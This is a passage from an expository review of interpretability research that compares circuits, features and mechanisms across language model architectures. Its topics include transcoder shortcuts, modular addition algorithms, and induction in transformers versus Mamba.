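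The search method also affects which circuit is found. Makou and colleagues compared circuits from ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, with circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, which estimates the effects from gradients. The circuits overlapped by 0.28 to 0.60, depending on the model. If researchers used different methods on different models, they could mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the models' circuits.

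However, two circuits can overlap moderately without being interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.46 between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's circuits for two variants of a task about which items in a text belong together. A variant's own circuit preserved 93% of the model's performance on it, but the other variant's circuit preserved only 39%. In Pythia-1B, Makou and colleagues' circuits had almost the same overlap, 0.47, and worked about equally well on one another's prompts. The two studies select edges differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but researchers can't tell from an overlap of about 0.5 whether two circuits do the same thing.

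### Unrelated tasks with overlapping circuits

High overlap can also be misleading. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits in five language models for six tasks, including addition, the John-and-Mary task and school science questions. They compared the parts of each circuit rather than its edges. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP layers, circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from a different method.

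Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP layers. These layers may do general work that almost any task needs. If the same were true of another model, its addition circuit could overlap strongly with Llama's even if the two models added numbers in completely different ways.

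Comparing the circuits with random ones wouldn't reveal this problem. Random circuits that each contain 10% of the parts overlap by about 0.05, so 0.56 looks like a strong match. Researchers should also compare one model's circuit for a task with the other model's circuits for unrelated tasks. Only the overlap beyond what unrelated tasks show is evidence of a common method.

The same control would be useful when one model is trained from another. Researchers can then compare edges without first matching features, because the parts keep their original numbering. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the 1,000 most important edges in a standard language model with those in a diffusion model trained from it. It treats high overlap as a sign that the second model reuses the first one's pathways, but some of those pathways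 may serve every task.

Circuits made of smaller parts are more specific to their tasks. When Li and Subramani used individual neurons, circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for two sets of questions from the same benchmark. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on that task by about 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did. But these circuits varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task.

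Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder features in only one model, Gemma-2-2B, and got results similar to those for neurons. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise finds that attribution graphs for two closely related concepts, truthfulness and reasoning, share only a small minority of their features. Describing circuits by their features therefore avoids much of the false overlap, but researchers would need many prompts to tell which features belong to the task and which to a particular prompt.

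### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

All these comparisons assume that the circuit describes the steps the model actually takes. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* argues that cross-layer transcoders have a systematic tendency to skip steps. Its main example is a hand-built network that takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and computes

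(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The first layer has four neurons, e, f, g and h, which detect whether the two inputs in each pair differ. For example, e = ReLU(a − b − 1) is 1 if a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is positive only if the inputs differ in both pairs.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced every layer's output perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. It had learned one first-layer feature for each of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and these features wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, breaking the connection between the layers destroys the answer, but the transcoder's circuit has no such connection. Separate transcoders, one for each layer, recovered both steps of the computation.

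The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. For each feature, it depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's output directions. If a feature writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write a direction of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Writing to another layer with an already active feature therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new one, so training favours early features that replace later ones.

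This could create false matches between models. Suppose a second network computed the same function in one step instead of two, using a single layer to recognise the same four input combinations. A cross-layer transcoder could still learn the same four features for both networks. Training one transcoder on both would probably make this more likely, because a shortcut that works for both networks reduces the error on each.

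Evidence from real models is less conclusive. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers.

The two methods can also give different accounts of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B correctly continues a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The separate transcoders have a feature for lists of present-tense verbs, which is also active in unrelated texts. Suppressing it made the model predict "selling" instead. In an invented licence, the same change favoured forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer transcoder has no equivalent feature, and its circuit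 makes the continuation look like pure memorisation. The post acknowledges that nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer version could be right, but the steering result suggests that it misses at least one step the model uses.

Ameisen and colleagues had already described a milder version of the problem. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but it hides an interaction the model may rely on, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other.

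When the internal states of Claude 3.5 Haiku or the small model were changed, the transcoder's predictions of the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the actual effects, but the errors grew considerably over later layers. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for short steps than for long paths, which are also the hardest to match between models.

The post proposes penalising each layer's output directions separately, or letting features write only to the next few layers. The evidence on the first idea is discouraging so far, as a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were spread across the layers. Researchers who find the same circuit in two models' transcoders still need to break the corresponding connections in the original models and check that the behaviour changes the same way.

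## Do different architectures carry out the same steps?

Researchers can check whether two models follow the same steps by working out how each one produces a behaviour and comparing the explanations. This takes a lot of manual work, so they have done it for only a few behaviours. The models compared range from tiny networks trained on arithmetic to transformers and state space models with billions of parameters.

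### One algorithm with different features

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations where doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and each operation can be undone by one in the set. The 120 ways of reordering five cards form a group. Addition modulo 12 also forms a group, and it works like the hours on a clock, so 5 + 9 = 2.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to take two operations, a and b, and output their combination, ab. They concluded that the networks do this in three steps:

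1. Turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, score the sum of the diagonal of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The score is highest when c = ab, because the two matrices then cancel out.

For addition modulo 12, the matrix for a number a can be a rotation by 30° × a. The inputs 5 and 9 give 150° + 270° = 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2. An answer's score is twice the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°, so the answer 2 gets a score of 2 and the answer 3 gets 1.73.

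These scores are close, so networks usually add up the scores from several "frequencies". At frequency 5, each hour is a rotation of 150°, and the wrong answer 3 scores −1.73. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the right answer a total of 4 and this wrong answer a total of 0. Many combinations of frequencies would work, so two networks can follow the same steps with different features.

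Other groups also have a finite list of basic matrix versions, called irreducible representations. Reorderings of five items have six, not counting a trivial one. Chughtai and colleagues analyzed a 128-neuron MLP that had learned two of the six. Seven neurons computed the one that gives only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, 119 computed one that uses 4×4 matrices, and the other 2 were never active. Removing the 4×4 version of ρ(ab) from the neurons raised the network's loss from almost 0 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 it would get by guessing.

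Chughtai and colleagues found the same three steps in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, with four seeds each. But networks with the same design and data often learned different representations. In 50 runs on the group of reorderings of five items, most networks learned two representations, some learned more, and none learned the one with 6×6 matrices. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, although they had more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern "weak universality", meaning networks share general principles but apply them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

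"A Toy Model of Universality" suggests that a "periodic table" of universal features may still exist for real tasks. For group operations, that table is the list of representations, which mathematicians already have. The list would make a good index because every network uses some of the representations and handles each one in the same way. However, networks might use different representations, so a circuit found in one could be missing from another.

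The three steps are in dispute. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a mechanism based on cosets instead. A coset is a set of operations with something in common, such as all the reorderings that move the first card to third place. The 4×4 matrices also encode which card goes where, so the two accounts overlap mathematically, and finding these matrices in a network's neurons is not enough to decide between the two accounts.

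### Clocks and pizzas

Addition modulo a number is the most closely studied of these tasks. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues argued that transformers learn two different algorithms for it, depending on whether they can learn where to attend or must attend equally to both inputs. Both algorithms place the inputs on a circle. The "clock" adds their angles, while the "pizza" takes the point halfway between them:

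clock = (cos(θa + θb), sin(θa + θb))

pizza = ½ (cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb)

For frequency f and modulus n, θa is 2πfa/n. On a 12-hour clock, the clock algorithm maps the inputs 1 and 3 to 4 o'clock, while the pizza algorithm maps them to their midpoint, which lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The inputs 7 and 9 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 are on this line through the centre, so later parts of the network can determine the answer from the line.

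The pizza algorithm has trouble with inputs on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line, so it doesn't identify the sum. A pizza network therefore needs other frequencies for such pairs, and its confidence depends on how far apart the inputs are, unlike a clock network's.

Researchers can't distinguish the two algorithms by checking how well each formula fits a network's outputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock and pizza formulas each explain 81% of the variance in artificial outputs from the other algorithm. A better measure, from the 2023 paper, is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs of inputs that are equally far apart, as a share of its total variation. Zhong and colleagues got 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The networks in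 *Grokking Can Be Steered* all scored at least 0.976, so they are clocks by this measure.

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

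In their account, the neurons do something similar with approximate cosets. On the 12-hour clock, a neuron with frequency 1 might respond most strongly when the answer is 1, 2 or 3. A neuron with frequency 5 might respond most strongly when the answer is 9, 2 or 7, because five hours is a small step at that frequency. If both neurons are strongly active, the answer is 2, the only number in both sets.

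McCracken and colleagues also derive how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For addition modulo 113, six frequencies give a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus ten times as large, eight frequencies are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which learned about n/2 frequencies for modulus n. Adding a layer or a learned embedding reduced this to a few.

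The account fits MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. When McCracken and colleagues replaced an MLP's neurons with simple waves in a and b, the network still got every answer right. For the later layers of transformers, they also needed waves in a + b, so the two architectures build up the sum differently.

Their algorithm is a loose template. It requires neurons with several frequencies that respond to different sets of possible answers, but it doesn't specify how the network computes those responses. They compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that run the same search algorithm with different data structures. It is reasonable to call these the same algorithm, but someone who knew only the template couldn't predict what patching a particular neuron would do.

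Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a more specific claim by comparing the networks' states. They model the input to each first-layer neuron as

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If the two are equal in every neuron, the neurons together contain only cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb, which are the two coordinates of the pizza, and the states form a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons keep the sine and cosine of each input separately. The states then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions.

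Across hundreds of trained networks, both kinds of transformer learned the disc, as did MLPs that add the two inputs' embeddings at the start. MLPs that receive the embeddings side by side learned the torus instead. The study also found the disc in the trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and it concludes that the clock does not arise naturally.

This need not conflict with the clock-like scores in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, because those scores are based on a network's output, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the first layer. A network could start with a disc and turn it into something close to a circle in later layers. The team found such changes in deeper networks.

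They treat the disc and the torus as one family, because adding the torus's coordinates (cos θa, sin θa, cos θb, sin θb) in pairs gives the disc's two coordinates. This map is linear, but no linear map can recover cos θa from those two coordinates. An index entry for cos θa would therefore fit one kind of MLP but have no linear counterpart in the transformers.

Whether all these networks work the same way depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. They all combine several periodic clues about the answer, but they use different frequencies, and only some keep the inputs separate in the first layer. The disagreement between the papers is mostly about how much of this detail should count as part of the circuit.

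### Number comparison in six transformers

Language models make this kind of comparison harder, because nobody has a complete list of the features they might use. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied how six transformers (four Qwen models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six were right at least 98% of the time.

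They patched one attention head at a time on questions whose answer was "No", replacing the head's output with its output from the same question with the numbers swapped. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the "Yes" answer. The table lists the three highest scores in each model.

| Model | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
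| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the two leading heads are in layer 24. Their outputs clearly separate "Yes" questions from "No" questions, and adding or subtracting the direction that separates them often flips the answer. Both heads receive information from a head in layer 20. One feeds a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other a neuron that promotes "No".

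Bhardia and colleagues found one or two such heads in every Qwen model and concluded that the family shares a circuit. The evidence is weaker for the connections than for the heads. The strongest connection they measured scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B.

They also conclude that Llama and Gemma spread the work over many heads. Gemma's scores fit this, but Llama's don't, since its top head stands out from the second more than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The models differ more convincingly in where the signal first appears. In the Qwen models, the two kinds of question are not yet visibly separate in the input to the leading heads' layer. In Llama they are separate by layer 13, two layers before its top head, and in Gemma they begin to separate around layer 18, seven layers before its top head. The top heads in Llama and Gemma seem to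 pass on or amplify a signal from earlier in the model.

This comparison relies on plots of the two directions in which the states vary most. A Qwen model could already hold the signal in a direction in which the states vary less, and these plots would not show it. Training a probe on the full state at each layer would be a better test.

All six models eventually have a state that separates the two kinds of question, so an index could list this signal for each of them. The signal would need a careful label, because the right answer was "Yes" whenever the first number was larger. It might represent "the answer is Yes" rather than "the first number is greater". Also asking questions such as "Is 1923 < 1987?" would distinguish these two possibilities.

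The index entry would also not identify which parts of Llama and Gemma produce the signal. Bhardia and colleagues did not trace connections in these models because they had no clear set of heads to start from, and they acknowledge that a widely distributed circuit might exist. If ten heads contributed equally, each might score only 0.1 when patched alone, even if together they did the same thing as two heads in Qwen. The study therefore shows that the same search succeeded in one family and not in two others, but it does not show that the steps differ.

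### How concentrated a circuit is

Such differences may come partly from the design of the attention layers. In many recent transformers, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, with three Pythia models, which don't. On the John-and-Mary task, removing one head did at least 80% of the possible damage in every Qwen model, while the Pythia models required two to five removals. On continuing repeated sequences, Qwen2.5-1.5B required 6 removals and Pythia-1.4B required 22.

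The two counts are not directly comparable. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each set of keys and values serves six attention heads, and Venkatesh notes that removing one set disrupts all the heads that share it. Six removals could therefore affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 removed from Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both the John-and-Mary task and factual questions was in the first attention layer. Damage there could disrupt text processing in general, so the head may not be part of a circuit for either task.

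Grouped-query attention also can't explain the number comparison results, because Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B use it too. Venkatesh acknowledges that Qwen and Pythia also differ in training data and tokenizer. Training otherwise matched models with and without grouped-query attention would isolate its effect.

### Features in Pythia and Mamba

State space models differ much more from transformers than one transformer family does from another. *Towards Universality* compares Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a state space model with the same tokenizer and training data. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the most correlated feature in any layer of Mamba, measured over a million tokens of text. They repeated this with other models to see how much of the mismatch came from the architecture.

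| Pythia's features compared with | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of dictionaries for the same model | 0.806 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Randomly generated dictionaries | Below 0.196 in 99% of cases |

Changing the seed lowered the average by 0.081, and also changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.044. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other copy of Pythia. Matching features also appeared in a similar order through the two models' layers. A feature in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 6 of Mamba's 24.

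This is good evidence that the two architectures represent much the same things, but the average somewhat overstates their similarity. The features that matched almost perfectly were mostly simple ones responding to a single token, which any model that reads the same text could easily have. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Mamba also has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had more candidates to match.

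Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture. They point out that two features with the same theme can have a low correlation because each responds more strongly to different examples.

A similar comparison shows why the baselines matter. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature in Pythia-70M. Two features counted as aligned if the overlap (Jaccard index) between the tokens on which they are active was above 0.35. The best match in the study scored only 0.41, which means that two features each active on 1,000 tokens would share about 580 of them.

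Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the scores, nearly all of which fell between 0.35 and 0.41. Oddly, simple features, such as those for single words, didn't score much higher. Perhaps most of the Mamba features are weakly active on nearly every token. Each would then overlap most with whichever Pythia feature is active most often, regardless of what either feature means. The paper leaves a chance baseline to future work, and without one the 99.98% is not evidence of shared features.

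### Induction without attention heads

Wang and colleagues also looked for Mamba's counterpart to the induction circuit, which predicts B when A appears again after A B. Mamba has no attention heads to do this. Instead, each layer has two ways to combine information from different tokens. A short convolution mixes the current token with the three before it. The result c then updates a running state h:

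hᵢ = F_a(cᵢ) · hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ)

F_a controls how much of the old state the model keeps, and F_b controls what it adds. The layer then reads from the running state in a way that also depends on the current token.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards by patching. They changed B in the prompt and put the resulting running state into the original run, just before the second A. This hurt the prediction most at layer 17 of 24. They then found that the important information had entered layer 17's running state at the token after B, where the convolution's window still includes both A and B. Patching either one's contribution at that token changed the prediction.

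Mamba and a transformer carry out much the same steps. Both combine A with B, store the pair and look it up when A appears again. A transformer needs two attention heads in different layers for this, while Mamba can do it in one layer, using the convolution to form the pair and the running state to store it.

Mamba also forms the pair one token later than a transformer does, which Wang and colleagues call "off by one". They saw the same tendency in an early look at the John-and-Mary task but don't know why it occurs. They judged the similarity between the circuits by inspection and have no score for it.

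### Associative recall in seven architectures

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, studied the same ability in small models they trained themselves. Each input is a list of key-value pairs followed by a query, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right answer is 3 because 3 followed C earlier in the list. The lists in the study had 32 pairs.

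To see how a model does this, they replaced the relevant key, the first C, so that the model could no longer answer. They then restored the original state at a single token, between the first and second layers, and checked whether the answer came back. The result depends on what the first layer has already done:

- If restoring the state at the value (3) works, the first layer has already copied the key's identity there. This is what the induction circuit in a transformer does.
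- If restoring it at the query (the last C) works, the first layer has already completed the whole lookup.
- If restoring it at the key works, the second layer does the lookup.

The table gives the percentage probability of the right answer for the widest version of each model. The Based model alternates short convolutions with a simplified kind of attention, and the models listed below it use other alternatives to standard attention.

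| Architecture | Original | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

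The transformer and Mamba both solve most examples, but restoring the state at the value fully recovers the transformer's performance and doesn't improve Mamba's at all. By this test, the two models use different mechanisms.

Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's layers and revised that conclusion. Mamba learned the task only if its convolution covered at least two tokens, the minimum for combining a key with its value. They repeated the restoration test on the convolution's output. In nine of the ten Mamba models that performed reasonably well, the key's identity had moved to the next key (F in the example), where the convolution can combine C with 3. Wang and colleagues found the same off-by-one position in a model trained on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues therefore conclude that Mamba does perform induction, with a convolution in place of the first attention head.

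The first test missed this because it examined the states only between layers, and Mamba forms the pair and looks it up within a single layer. Researchers who compare architectures only at layer boundaries could therefore mistake a difference in where the steps happen for a difference in the steps themselves.

Arora and colleagues designed a second task in which related keys and values need not be next to each other, so a short convolution is less suitable. Mamba learned this task even with its convolutions removed, and gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%. Restoring the state at the value now mostly repaired its performance. Without convolutions, Mamba had learned to spread induction over two layers, as a transformer does.

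### Retrieval in larger models

The models that Arora and colleagues trained have only a few layers. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a mechanism shared by pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They studied MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which the model must give the letter of the right option. One part of the model, a "gather" head, condenses each option into the state at the option's last token. An "aggregate" head then uses these summaries to retrieve the right letter.

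In a cut-down version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing either head reduced MMLU accuracy from 66% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Scores on knowledge tests that don't require choosing a letter stayed at 39%. Bick and colleagues found a similar reliance on a few heads in two state space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. Llamba is weaker evidence because its developers trained it to imitate Llama, so it could have learned the mechanism from Llama.

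A state space model has "heads" only in a broader sense. Simplify the running state to a single number, with hᵢ = aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢxᵢ and output yᵢ = cᵢhᵢ. Writing out the earlier states gives

yᵢ = Σ cᵢ (aᵢ aᵢ₋₁ … aⱼ₊₁) bⱼ xⱼ, summed over all tokens j ≤ i

A state space model's output is a weighted sum of earlier tokens, as in attention, so researchers can plot the weights and compare them with an attention head's. But the model can't choose its weights as freely as attention can. If its state is multiplied by 0.9 at every step, the weight on a token ten steps back shrinks to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of what it would be without the decay. Bick and colleagues found that state space models have smoother patterns of weights than transformers and need more heads to match them at retrieving information.

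*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in an idealised setting. Attention selects among stored tokens, while a state space model has to keep the candidates separate in its running state. The state space model has to be exponentially wider to improve at the same rate.

Bick and colleagues found that in hybrid models, which have both kinds of layer, the attention layers carry out the aggregate step. This suggests that attention layers are better suited to it. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that in hybrids, heads that work out a task from examples in the prompt are mainly in the attention layers. These heads also drive this ability in transformers and in Mamba, but much less in Mamba's successor, Mamba2. A mechanism can therefore be important in both a transformer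 and one state space model, but much less important in another state space model.

### What an index needs when parts have no counterpart

The table compares the information in the models' states, the steps they follow and the parts that carry out those steps.

| Models | Information | Steps | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks for modular addition | Periodic features, with different frequencies | Alike in outline, disputed in detail | Different neurons, with or without attention |
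| Qwen, Llama and Gemma comparing numbers | A signal that separates "Yes" from "No" in all six | Traced only in Qwen | One or two main heads in Qwen, unclear in the others |
| Pythia and Mamba | Close matches for most features | Alike for induction | Two attention heads in one, a convolution and a running state in the other |

Heads and neurons are the least likely to carry over to another architecture, so an index can't describe a circuit as a list of them. It would have to describe how one piece of information leads to another. For example, storing "3 came after C" makes the model predict 3 when C appears again. Researchers could then look for whatever does this in each model.

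The index would also need to allow for differences in position. A transformer combines C with 3 at the token 3, while Mamba does so one token later. Wang and colleagues matched features by their activity on the same token. This method would give a low score to two features with the same meaning if one always activated one token after the other. Comparing activity at nearby tokens too would fix this, but the extra comparisons would produce more matches by chance.

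Mamba's running state is a bigger problem because Mamba stores its pairs there, within a layer, while the dictionaries that Wang and colleagues trained cover only the residual stream. An index built from residual streams would miss the central step of the induction circuit. Adding a dictionary for the running state may not be enough, because a transformer keeps each pair at its own token and Mamba keeps them all together. For a list of 32 pairs, describing one running state would take at least 32 active dictionary entries, while the transformer spreads the same information over 32 tokens.

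Some steps in one architecture may have no counterpart in another. For example, Grant's recurrent network kept a running count, but the transformer did not. An index could list "the count so far" for both, but it would have to record whether each model carries an entry forward or recomputes it. Researchers can find that out only by intervening in each model.
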